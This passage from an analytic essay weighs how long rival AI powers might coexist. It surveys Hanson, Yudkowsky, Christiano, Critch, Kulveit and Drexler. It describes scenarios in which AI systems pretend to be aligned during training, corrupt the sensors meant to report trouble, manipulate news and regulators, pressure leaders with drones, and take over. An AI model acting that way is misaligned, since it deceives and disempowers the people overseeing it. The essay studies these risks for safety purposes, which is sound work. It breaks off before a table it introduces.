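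Neither invention would by itself put anyone in charge of the world. Industry replaced farming without uniting the countries that industrialized. But one power could use the upheaval to overcome the rest, as in Bostrom's second transition. So if no one wins during the em era, the multipolar world would last at least a year or two, but the estimate doesn't limit how much longer it could last.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Hanson measures the era from when the economy has settled into its new growth rate. He told MIT IDE that the em revolution could happen within five years once it appeared, and in his talk he allowed for ten years or less. Counting from the start of a five-year transition would give a total of six or seven years, most of it before the era Hanson describes.

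### Many ems, but how many powers?

Hanson starts from a multipolar world in the book more than he derives one. In his 2015 research proposal, *AI As Software Broad Analysis* (George Mason University), he calls the book an analysis of a multipolar scenario. His main tool is supply and demand analysis, which works best with many buyers and sellers and little regulation. In the talk, he says this means looking at a world "where no one's in charge".

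The book does describe forces that would keep power divided. Physical transport seems very slow to fast minds, which encourages each city to produce what it needs locally. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of cities and firms, so no clan can count on staying in control. A world authority trying to limit copying would need intense surveillance, which Hanson thinks would be hard to manage.

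Other features point the other way. Hanson expects cities and firms to be more unequal in size than they are now, and big wars to be more common even if small ones are rarer. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put short-lived copies of itself in positions of trust. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he expects "winner-take-all effects" among minds, with trillions of copies of each of a few very docile people. That would not create a singleton, since copies of one person can work for rival cities, but it would remove much of the variety that a balance of power might depend on.

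Because ems live so fast, Caplan pointed out, a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation would add up to a very high risk in one human generation. If the risk were 5% in each five-week career, the chance of at least one conflict over two years, or about 20 careers, would be about 64%. Yudkowsky doubted that ems would put up with human owners for more than a week of human time. Hanson's answer is that ems would leave retired humans alone because both groups would depend on the same laws, which he says is also why workers today leave pensioners alone. If he is wrong, humans lose control early in the era, but the ems who take over could still be divided among themselves.

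### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson gave his fullest reasons for expecting several powers in an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

Hanson's example of such an attempt was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to make better tools, and then use those to make even better ones. Hanson thought that if any small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world this way, it should have been this one, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that better tools require not only a few great insights but also thousands of small improvements,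 which come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson expected the same of emulations. He thought dozens of groups would try to build them once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. News of the first success would attract enormous investment, and the leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper and win over regulators and customers, while its methods leaked to competitors. Hanson thought a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but no more. He also thought faster growth modes, or the limits to growth, might arrive within a few years.

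A one-year lead is a problem for Hanson's argument because the era would last only about that long. If the leader's output doubled every month for a year while its rivals stood still, it would grow about 4,000-fold. His argument works only if the leader can't grow like that alone, either because its first ems are too expensive or because it needs parts, energy and ideas from everyone else.

Yudkowsky challenged this last assumption. He imagined a world with advanced nanotechnology, in which a small factory can make almost anything, including another factory. One team develops working emulations a day before its rivals and runs them at 10,000 times human speed. In an hour they do about a year's work and raise their speed to 100,000 times human speed. In the next hour they do ten years' work. By the time the second team is ready, it may have no chance. Yudkowsky did not think this future was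 likely, because he expected someone to build a dangerous AI first. He claimed that races become less stable as each competitor depends less on outside suppliers. He conceded that if the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead would give no special advantage.

Hanson replied with an old essay of his about what he called dreams of autarky. He wrote that people who picture the future keep imagining small groups that can supply all their own needs, even though the modern world's wealth comes from specialisation and trade. Small groups can do more alone than they once could, but still far less than they can by trading. Yudkowsky answered that computers already go against this pattern, because most do their own calculations on general-purpose processors even though sending data to a distant specialist chip costs almost nothing.

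Shulman, who took part in the debate, thought no American or Chinese president who understood emulation would leave it to a private firm. A government, he argued, could scan only people it trusted and keep their copies loyal by the methods he later described for superorganisms. With enough computers, it could get billions of years of skilled work done and extend its control over the planet. Hanson compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants". He said that firms would scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power, and that copies might well quarrel, as twins and ideologues do. He saw emulation as one more technology that lowers costs, unlike nuclear weapons, which are only good for war.

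Hanson makes the stronger case about private firms. Competitors copy one another, and few teams in the history of computing have kept a decisive lead by using tools they built themselves. But he gives no strong reason why a government would behave like a firm, and Shulman's scenario needs only one government that doesn't and that gets far enough ahead. Hanson's multipolar world therefore depends on states either staying close to one another in capability or not intervening.

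### Three eras and no emulations

The estimate rests on only three human eras, one of them unfinished, and the evidence for the oldest is thin. Hanson had just two population figures for the time before 10,000 BC, and he assumed steady growth between them partly because genetic evidence could not rule it out. He sometimes dates farming from about 10,000 years ago and sometimes from about 4700 BC, when it began to dominate the economy. His date for the start of industry is 1730, 1903 or 2020, depending on the model.

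The pattern has also failed once. In Hanson's preferred model, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial era had seen only as much growth as foraging or farming did. He tested his models by refitting them to data up to 1900. One predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the following century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the change to industry 40 years too late. He concluded that these methods predict timing less reliably than growth rates, and the length of an era depends on timing.

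History may also have no separate eras to measure. Many researchers have described growth as one continuous acceleration. Hanson found that the simplest curve of that kind fits much worse than his own, with an average error of 10% against less than 2%. It also implies infinite output in 2004. But his curves had more adjustable parameters, so they would have fit somewhat better anyway.

The largest problem with Hanson's estimate is that no one has emulated a human brain, while AI has advanced by training software on data, and much faster than the researchers he questioned would have predicted. If ordinary AI reaches human level first, there may be no period in which emulations do most of the work, in which case his estimate of its length would not apply. Hanson returned to the subject ten years after his book came out, in *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026), a talk for the Foresight Institute in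 Puerto Rico.

The growth argument also applies to machines other than ems. Any machine that could replace human workers and that factories could make quickly might speed up the economy in the same way. If the economy again doubled every month, ten doublings would still take ten months. Hanson's reasons for expecting several powers may not all apply to other kinds of AI. Trade and leaks would hold back a leader in any kind of software, but an AI's copies need not quarrel as copies of a human might. In 2015 he proposed studying this case, a multipolar world in which AI grows out of a steady accumulation of ordinary software, but the proposal included no figure for how long that world would last.

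## How long do rival AI systems coexist in Christiano's and Critch's stories?

Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch wrote stories about a multipolar world that grows out of ordinary software, the case for which Hanson gave no figure. In their stories, AI systems spread through the economy and people lose control of them, but no single system becomes dominant. Both writers give figures relevant to how long people would stay in charge, ranging from about a year to a few decades, but neither says how long the world would stay multipolar.

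### A whimper or a bang

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) assumes that people have put AI to work throughout society without learning how to make it reliably try to do what they intend. He wrote it as an alternative to the picture of one malicious AI that surprises its makers and overpowers everyone.

In the first part of the essay, the trouble comes from goals that are easy to measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps whatever scores well, so it will find the second method too. For a while people notice such tricks and improve the measures, but eventually this becomes too complicated for them and they automate it as well. Companies come to profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors own more and more on paper, while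 their AI advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. A state that slows these changes soon falls behind the others.

Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer. Even historians might find no date on which human control ended.

The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because pleasing the trainers is a good way to gain influence. If people then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed well behaved, they would also reward the ones that were only pretending. These systems would stay useful until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. That failure might come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when a few breakdowns set off many more. It might also come quietly, when military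 leaders give an order that has no effect.

Christiano's essay gives no timeline. He says only that he would be afraid even if people had several years to respond. He does hint at a very long multipolar future when he writes that by the time we spread through the stars, our present values will be one force among many.

In the discussion below the essay, Christiano called that sentence the most misleading one about timing. He expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before explosive technological progress. If there were a Dyson sphere (a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy) in 2050, he doubted that anyone would care much about what had happened in 2048 and 2049. When Shulman questioned him about robot armies, he agreed that they would take over soon after things went wrong, perhaps about a year later.

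That year is a stated but offhand estimate, and it covers only the last stage of the story. It excludes the earlier period, when people could still have changed the outcome, and everything after the AI systems take over.

### What the winners do next

At the end of the second part, people face powerful influence-seeking systems that they can't get rid of. Christiano does not say whether these systems would then fight, merge or continue to coexist.

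The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that AI systems would rebel together. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He added that the world could not easily recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this hardly makes such an event likely. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that something similar had happened in China, where many military commanders became warlords at about the same time without close coordination. The warlords divided the country from 1916 to 1928. Dai used the case to show how such a breakdown could start. It is weak evidence for how long the aftermath of an AI revolt would last, but it shows that a general revolt can leave more rival powers than there were before.

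Shulman thought halfway outcomes were mostly unstable, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to repair the rest, and people who had lost the ability to repair anything would soon lose everything else. But he could imagine one stable mixture, in which AI systems and their robot armies take over the United States and China while Japan's stay under human control, and all three states survive from then on. In that world, the loss of human control in some countries would not end multipolarity, which would last indefinitely.

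### Three to thirty years

In April 2021 Christiano published a longer story on the same theme. AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and soon people can judge their work only by its results. People deal with early frauds easily by adding cameras, audits and heavier penalties. They could still shut the systems down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Treaties and regulations keep people safe, although no human understands how they work. In the end machines corrupt the sensors meant to report trouble, and people are dead or powerless.

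Christiano guessed that the transition from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity, the point at which technology advances beyond human comprehension, would take between 3 and 30 years. His story assumes about 3 years, which he thought was a bit fast. He wrote that a much faster version would be scarier and that a much slower one would give people time to solve the problem.

This is the most useful estimate stated in either author's stories, but it is loose. It spans a factor of ten, and Christiano said it depended largely on where one draws the line for "weird". The period it covers ends at the singularity rather than at a loss of control. In a story where things go badly, people lose control by about then, so the estimate is roughly an upper limit on how long they stay in charge after the world becomes weird.

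It is also conditional on failure. Christiano said in 2019 that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the 2021 story, he made the technical problem harder and society more competent than he expected, so he was not describing the future he thought most likely.

When a reader asked why the AI systems in this story all seemed to be on the same side, Christiano answered that they weren't. He imagined them competing constantly, mostly in dull ways, like the marketing systems of two hamburger chains. He thought that if many of them happened to prefer an outcome in which people were deceived, they would tend to bring it about, but he had no strong view on whether they would need to coordinate openly. The rivalry can therefore continue during and after the loss of human control, and the story includes no event that ends it.

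### What a slow takeoff adds

In his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which a complete four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. The definition also implies an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. It reflects his expectation that weaker AI would transform the economy well before anyone built a superintelligence. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes the definition beside Bostrom's ranges. A takeoff can be slow in Christiano's sense and still last only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

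Christiano's definition sets a minimum length only for the boom. It implies that rival companies or countries coexist for at least the four years of that first doubling if they share in the growth and none pulls far ahead, but the definition itself doesn't assume that no one will.

Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A comment that is evidently his, under the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, raised his estimate from 30% to 40–50%.

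A simple model in the comment shows why the change matters less than it seems to. It assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and would fully double with a little human growth. It doubles again in the fifth year alone. Tripling is therefore roughly the dividing line between a slow takeoff and a fast one, with faster growth in AI output counting as fast. Most of the probability the author gave to a fast takeoff was for cases close to this line, and he gave less than 10% to a sudden leap. So in nearly all the worlds he had in mind, AI would visibly contribute to the economy for several years before it outproduced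 people.

### The Production Web

Critch told his stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The main one, the Production Web, has several versions.

In the first version, technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than anyone else. Together they form a web that can operate without any outside supplier. One of these companies then develops software that does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who retire on generous terms.

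People are pleased at first, because goods become plentiful and cheap. Even company directors can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or only placating it. Lawyers can't bring a convincing case, since cases under American competition law depend mainly on harm to consumers. By the time everyone realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

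Critch gives only one length of time in this version: most of the companies replace their workers "within a few years", counted from an unstated point after the web forms. He gives no date for the loss of control or for human extinction. The companies are still separate when the last people die, and they could go on trading for centuries.

### Why it doesn't matter who goes first

Critch changed the details to show that the ending doesn't depend on them. In one variant, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Governments that want to shut the web down would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

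Critch calls such a course of events a robust agent-agnostic process. "Agent-agnostic" means it makes little difference who carries out each step, and "robust" means the process recovers from disturbances. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to stay behind.

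In the Production Web, competition drives automation. A company that leaves people in charge of its decisions takes longer over them, loses business to faster companies and shrinks. If it automates to avoid this, there is one more automated company. Either way, the automated share of the economy grows, even if no one wants it to. A regulator who closed the most reckless company wouldn't stop this, because its customers would go to the next one.

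Removing one company or fixing one AI system would do little to keep people in charge for longer. Critch thinks it would help more to reduce the pressure to produce and to build institutions in which companies could cooperate. He adds that some processes of this kind are useful. For example, private regulators who competed to find better ways of controlling AI might keep up with the technology.

A commenter raised a good objection to the slow versions of these stories. They require people to keep failing to coordinate for years, while the danger becomes more visible and a shutdown is still possible. The longer the process takes, the more chances people have to end it. If they had a 10% chance of succeeding each year, for instance, they would have about a 65% chance of succeeding within ten years.

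### Fourteen months or so

The objection is weaker against Critch's fast version, which does not unfold over years. Its main actors are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make and carry out contracts without human managers.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and releases free software for building DAOs that trade in it |
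| Day 60 | Dozens of DAOs are operating |
| Day 90 | Many can reliably predict how companies, governments and the stock market will behave |
| Day 150 | DAOs have business deals with almost every major company |
| Months 6 to 12 | One DAO buys control of large property companies and builds free homes, reaching 100,000 a day |
| Start of year two | A DAO arranges worldwide nuclear disarmament, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to encourage them |
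| The following months | Three DAOs cover the Earth with factories, and people realise that they can't stop them |

From about day 90, DAOs run anonymous news sites, at first to leak information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. In the second half of the year, they choose news articles that keep the public cheerful, and many homeowners receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from calling for regulation. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be doing good.

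In Critch's story, humans lose control a little over a year after day 1, perhaps at 14 months. Critch dates the events but never gives a total, so this duration is implied. He says he takes no position on how fast such a story could really happen. His dates show how the steps might fit together, and they deserve no more weight as a forecast than the dates in any other scenario.

In the last stage, which is the most relevant to rivalry, each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more every day until it exhausts its resources. If none stopped, the number would grow sixfold each day. At that rate, a DAO starting with a single factory could put one on every square kilometre of land in less than 11 days. A competitor that began a day later would have only a sixth as many factories.

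One of the three DAOs takes the lead, but to avoid conflict, all three agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. The sectors widen as they extend into space, so each DAO can keep expanding without crossing a border. Each also fortifies its sector in case of a later war.

The agreement is a truce rather than a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because no authority enforces it and the parties expect that it might fail. The world remains multipolar for as long as the truce holds, but Critch doesn't say how long that would be. He also gives little reason for the leader to accept the truce. Factories multiply sixfold a day, so a leader willing to wait a week might have been able to take everything. His story illustrates that rivals could outlast humanity without showing that they would.

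In Critch's other fast story, the flash war, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if it detects an attack. The multipolar world ends when a system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. People may have had no part in the decision, or they may have believed a false alarm. Critch doesn't say how long the standoff lasts. It could last for decades, as the nuclear standoff has, and then end within hours. He thinks a slower war would be somewhat less likely to cause extinction, because someone would have time to propose peace.

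### Would a loyal machine abandon its owners?

Critch and Christiano discussed Critch's post at length in the comments. They agreed that the Production Web would be a disaster but disagreed about what would have to go wrong to cause it.

Christiano doubted that the companies would stop serving their shareholders unless their AI systems were already disloyal. A loyal AI chief executive would automate, trade and invest as quickly as its competitors because its shareholders would want it to, and it would spend the proceeds as they wished. If oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it did to secure electricity. It would also have good reason to warn the board about where things were heading.

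Christiano accepted that competition favours those who reinvest the most, but he thought the effect was tiny. Suppose the average owner saves 99% of income and one careful owner saves only 95%, spending the rest on human welfare. Christiano estimated that the careful owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. On the simplest model, where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his point. On that model, the share would halve only after the economy had doubled about 25 times, which would take almost six centuries at today's growth rate, or about two years if output doubled every month. He added that taxes and wars already redistribute wealth much faster than this.

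Critch replied that loyalty is a matter of degree. In his story, each board begins by meeting its AI chief executive regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back. The AI may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all of them kept up the meetings, but they have no way of agreeing to do so, and competition law may forbid it. Bargaining fails early, while people are still in charge, and after that each board gives up control voluntarily.

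He supported this by pointing out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. As an illustration, if each unsupervised decision preserved 99.99% of the fit between a company's behaviour and its owners' wishes, half of the fit would be gone after about 6,900 decisions. That would take 19 years at one decision a day, but less than ten months at one an hour. On this picture, human control lasts for a certain number of decisions, so it ends sooner if machines make decisions faster.

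Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting further from what they really want is a textbook case of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve. He argued that solving it would remove most of the danger, and that small errors needn't add up as they do in Critch's numbers, because a loyal system could notice them and correct its course.

Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that a few governments have legal authority over the leading companies and the physical power to coerce them. If those governments had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that an unregulated race was about to kill everyone, including their own leaders. There were few enough of these governments to strike a bargain, and they could accept some loss of efficiency because they were rich. He allowed that this might change if AI let small firms or countries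 match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

Critch doubted that people would become alarmed in time. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within one, a subculture that cares more about efficiency emerges and makes its country slightly more productive each year. The change is never large enough to make world leaders negotiate. The other culture has to copy the subculture to keep up, and eventually the efficient subcultures dominate both.

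Their final disagreement bears on whether the machines would stay divided. Critch suggested that the efficient parts of each society would share a simple goal, and so would cooperate better with one another than their host societies could. If he is right, the rivals may come to act as one, and the multipolar world could end soon after human control does. Christiano asked for an example and tried one himself, in which an American manufacturer gives its best methods to Chinese competitors. The manufacturer would lose money, and the market would punish it. He saw no reason why companies that existed to produce would share more freely than countries do, so on his argument the companies would stay rivals.

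On Christiano's argument, human control and rivalry could both continue indefinitely if people learn to build loyal AI, because competition alone erodes human values too slowly to matter. If they don't, the trouble comes within his range of 3 to 30 years. Critch thinks loyal AI would not be enough by itself. Unless companies and countries also learn to bargain, competition would end human control, after a period that ranges in his stories from little more than a year to an unstated number of years.

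Critch thought rivalry a likelier cause of disaster than consolidation. He put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. We can't infer from these probabilities how long the rivals would coexist before a disaster.

Christiano has the stronger argument about efficiency, because looking after people would cost a very rich economy little. Critch is more convincing about the early stages, when companies have thin margins and a month's delay may lose a market. Each board decides how much supervision to give up during those early stages, before the later wealth can help it.

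### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, extends the argument from companies to society in general. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. According to the summary in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), as AI takes over the work, people become less central to running these systems and less able to keep them in line with human values. This can happen without any AI seizing power.

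Researchers can't estimate how long the decline would take without knowing the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and these are hard to find. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding them among the research priorities set out by Kulveit and colleagues. The paper also warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority, and suggests that long-running studies could detect the trend earlier.

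*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a non-linear process involving many agents, in which minor disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. On this account, ten years of slow decline would not show that another ten were left.

Other writers describe stages that would lengthen or shorten the process. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone, which would keep some people involved for longer. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), people hand over one decision after another because the AI decides better, until it seems irrational to decide anything for themselves. They also lose skills such as critical thinking. That would make the last steps quicker, since people who had forgotten how to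 run a power grid or a court could not easily take back control of it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like these for assuming, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. Its examples include a 2025 paper by Krook, who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy during which nobody challenges the AI systems. Strikes, elections, chip shortages and ordinary recessions could all delay automation, and a visible accident could reverse some of it. A scenario that assumes no such interruptions therefore gives roughly the shortest time in which people could lose control by this route.

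The answer also depends on what counts as losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their practical influence and have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. A parliament whose votes no longer changed anything would meet the first condition, but not the second if its members could still order the machines switched off and be obeyed. In Critch's slow story, directors stop understanding their own companies well before the factories become impossible to close. By this strict test, people are still in charge during that interval, and Critch doesn't say how long it lasts.

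## Why do Drexler and others think many AI systems could coexist for a long time?

In Critch's and Christiano's stories, AI systems stay divided mainly because nothing in the plot unites them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler gives reasons why such a division might last. He argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own ambitions, and that a well-prepared world could withstand such an agent if somebody built one. Other writers have reached similar conclusions based on the physics of computing, the history of technology and the pace of AI research. None of them gives a number of years.

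### Intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler started from services AI companies were already selling, such as translation, image recognition and internet search. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, these services expand until they cover, at a superintelligent level, almost every task people want done. One of the services is developing new ones. A customer describes a need, and AI tools interpret the request, ask questions, propose designs, build and test a system, and monitor how it performs.

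AI could speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself. Drexler reasons that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. But the AI tools used in research remain separate from the systems they help build, and a finished system can stay unchanged until its developers replace it.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system might know more psychology, history and chemistry than any person, because such knowledge helps it choose the right words. Its task is still only to turn one text into another, and money or weapons would not help it do that. Many specialized systems like this could together do whatever a general-purpose superintelligence could, although none of them would have goals for the wider world.

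Drexler accepts that someone might build an agent with such plans, and he thinks good services would make that easier. But he argues that people would already have superintelligent services by the time a superintelligent agent appeared, so the agent would be one powerful system among many.

Drexler also doubts that competition would force people to hand over strategic decisions. He argues that speed often matters most in tactics, but quality matters more in strategy, and a system that could make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority. In Critch's scenario, company boards give up theirs because every meeting with their AI chief executive slows them down. Drexler's argument is persuasive for decisions that come up a few times a year, but his distinction between tactics and strategy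 does not cover the thousands of small decisions through which Critch's companies slip out of control.

### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Bostrom's book describes several "superpowers" an AI might have, including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. An agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that only has to be enormous by present standards.

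A superintelligent system would have supercapabilities, but these would give it a superpower only if everyone else were far behind. For example, a system that could find a flaw in any of today's software within a second would have a supercapability, but it would have no superpower if its rivals had equally good systems and had already repaired their software.

Drexler argues that superintelligence alone would not make its owner dominant. He accepts, however, that a developer who applies AI to AI research could quickly gain a large lead over its rivals, and that this lead could give it a decisive strategic advantage.

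### A world prepared for hostile agents

Drexler's most important argument for long coexistence is that people could use superintelligent services to build purely defensive systems, which would keep everyone physically safe whatever hostile agents wanted. States now protect themselves partly with offensive weapons, so each side's precautions alarm the other.

| Step | What happens | Safety margin |
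|---|---|---|
| Design contests | Some AI systems invent attacks while others design defences | Simulations assume the attackers' ideas work well, and give the defenders far more resources |
| Early deployment | Builders install the best defences before they need them | More equipment and computing power than the contests called for |
| Surveillance | Monitors estimate the most physical harm that an untrustworthy party could do | Estimates allow for the worst attacks found in the contests |
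| Physical security | Security systems stop threats before they can do damage | More force than the estimates require |

The third step concerns physical capabilities, so it could work even if nobody could tell what an AI's intentions were. A crude version might have to restrict everyone's resources severely, but Drexler presumes that better designs could use milder restrictions. As for hacking, he notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security.

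How long the defences would hold depends mostly on the first step. To be thorough, the contests would have to explore nearly every weapon that physics allows, at least on paper. If they succeeded, no later invention could upset the balance, which would rule out Bostrom's route to a singleton through a second technological transition. If they missed a weapon, the coexistence would last until someone found it. Drexler sets no time limit on this world and doesn't estimate how long it would take to build.

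One reader pointed out that the plan seems to need a period in which well-meaning people have superintelligent services and can prepare before they face hostile agents. Suppose the services become good enough in 2030 and the defences take five years to build. The plan then works only if nobody releases a hostile superintelligence before 2035, but the same services would make a hostile superintelligence easier to build every year.

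### Would the security services be a singleton?

Drexler calls these security services impartial but doesn't say who would run them, and that determines whether the world would stay multipolar. A single organisation that could stop every army would probably be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if it never governed anyone. His definition depends on what an agency can do, and nobody could resist this one if it began to collect taxes. In that case, the multipolar world would end as soon as the defences worked, even if many governments and AI systems survived under their protection.

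Alternatively, each major power could run its own defences, all good enough to make attack pointless. With no agency above the others, the world might stay multipolar indefinitely. If one power wanted to stop admitting inspectors and the rest could compel it to continue, they would amount to a singleton. If they couldn't, the arrangement would last only while every power thought it worthwhile.

Drexler lists the possible diversity of coexisting legal systems among several questions his short analysis can't explore. He does reject the most familiar kind of singleton, an AI agent that takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. He thinks people could not agree on a definition of those values or trust a machine to apply them, and that an attempted takeover would provoke powerful opponents to act first. This last objection could also apply to his own plan, because a state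 that saw a rival building worldwide surveillance and unbeatable defences might act before it knew whether they were impartial.

### Many systems, perhaps one owner

Drexler expects the world's total AI capacity to greatly exceed that of any single system. He therefore thinks it unlikely that a superintelligence will be shut in a box with less capable humans outside, as older discussions of AI safety often imagined. An AI design is software, so people can train and run it as many times as they like, on different data and for different purposes. Whoever can build one dangerous system can also build others of equal ability to check it. Drexler thinks designers could prevent these systems from colluding by giving them different knowledge and having some find fault with the others' proposals.

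Drexler compares one AI system with all the rest, but whether a world is multipolar depends on how one *owner* compares with the rest. Suppose a company ran a million AI systems that together did 60% of the world's AI work. Each system would still be tiny beside the total, as Drexler expects, but the company's systems would do more work than everyone else's combined.

Drexler leaves the question of ownership open in the next chapter. Automated research could continue in many independent groups, as it did when he wrote. But if progress became very steep and depended on tools that their owners did not share, wide gaps could open between groups, "effectively centralizing strong capabilities in a leader". His model is compatible with either result because it describes how AI work might be organised. A world of comprehensive AI services could still be a singleton if one party controlled them.

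### After language models

In 2023 Drexler revisited much of his report in light of language models such as GPT-4. He thought its general picture fitted them well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but companies instead trained general models and adapted them to translate, summarise, write code or answer medical questions. He took this as a sign that general abilities can support narrow roles.

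Drexler also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely. He had argued in 2019 that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services, but he accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument. A model with no goals of its own can play the part of an agent that has them, and can even propose plans for world conquest if someone prompts it to.

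Drexler's update skipped the chapters on superpowers, defences and concentration, so he did not say how language models affect the arguments most relevant to how long a multipolar world would last. Language models seem to weaken the argument about defences, which depends on services arriving well before agents. If one model can both provide the services and act as the agent, there may be little time to prepare.

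Richard Ngo had raised a related objection when the report came out, in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), whose title uses the initials of Drexler's model. He broadly agreed that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did, but he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge into something like one goal-directed agent. In his view, the model might describe the first stage of AI development correctly and still be a poor guide to the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

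Some readers thought agents would outcompete tools because an agent can improve things that a tool can't, including its own thinking. Drexler's defenders answered that separate services could make those improvements. They added that developers at the time only knew how to build systems with limited planning horizons, and would find it easier to link many of these than to build one long-term planner. That second argument has weakened as general models have learned to carry out long tasks as agents. One critic told Drexler that dividing intelligence into services would either lose what matters about it or leave one service intelligent enough to pose the whole danger by itself.

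How long a multipolar world lasts depends on how many agents the services become. If each large company assembles its own agent, the world will contain several powerful agents and remain multipolar, though perhaps without Drexler's defences. Only convergence across companies and countries would produce a singleton. Ngo's objection therefore weakens the case for safe coexistence more than it weakens the case for long coexistence.

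### Sharing a larger total

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler suggests that governments could keep competing in the near term while preparing to switch, late in the competition, to defensive systems that all sides can verify. *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) calls mutual defensive stability a "feasible end-state" for strategic competition. "End-state" suggests that the arrangement would last, but he doesn't say how long.

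Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains why rivals might accept such an arrangement. If AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, a power would gain much more from the growth than from a bigger share. He assumes the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same.

Suppose two powers each hold half of today's resources. Each can settle for half of the larger total that growth would produce, or fight for 90% of it. On Drexler's assumption, the growth is worth about 12 times as much to each power as raising its share from 50% to 90%. The table shows the chance of winning a power would need before it preferred to fight.

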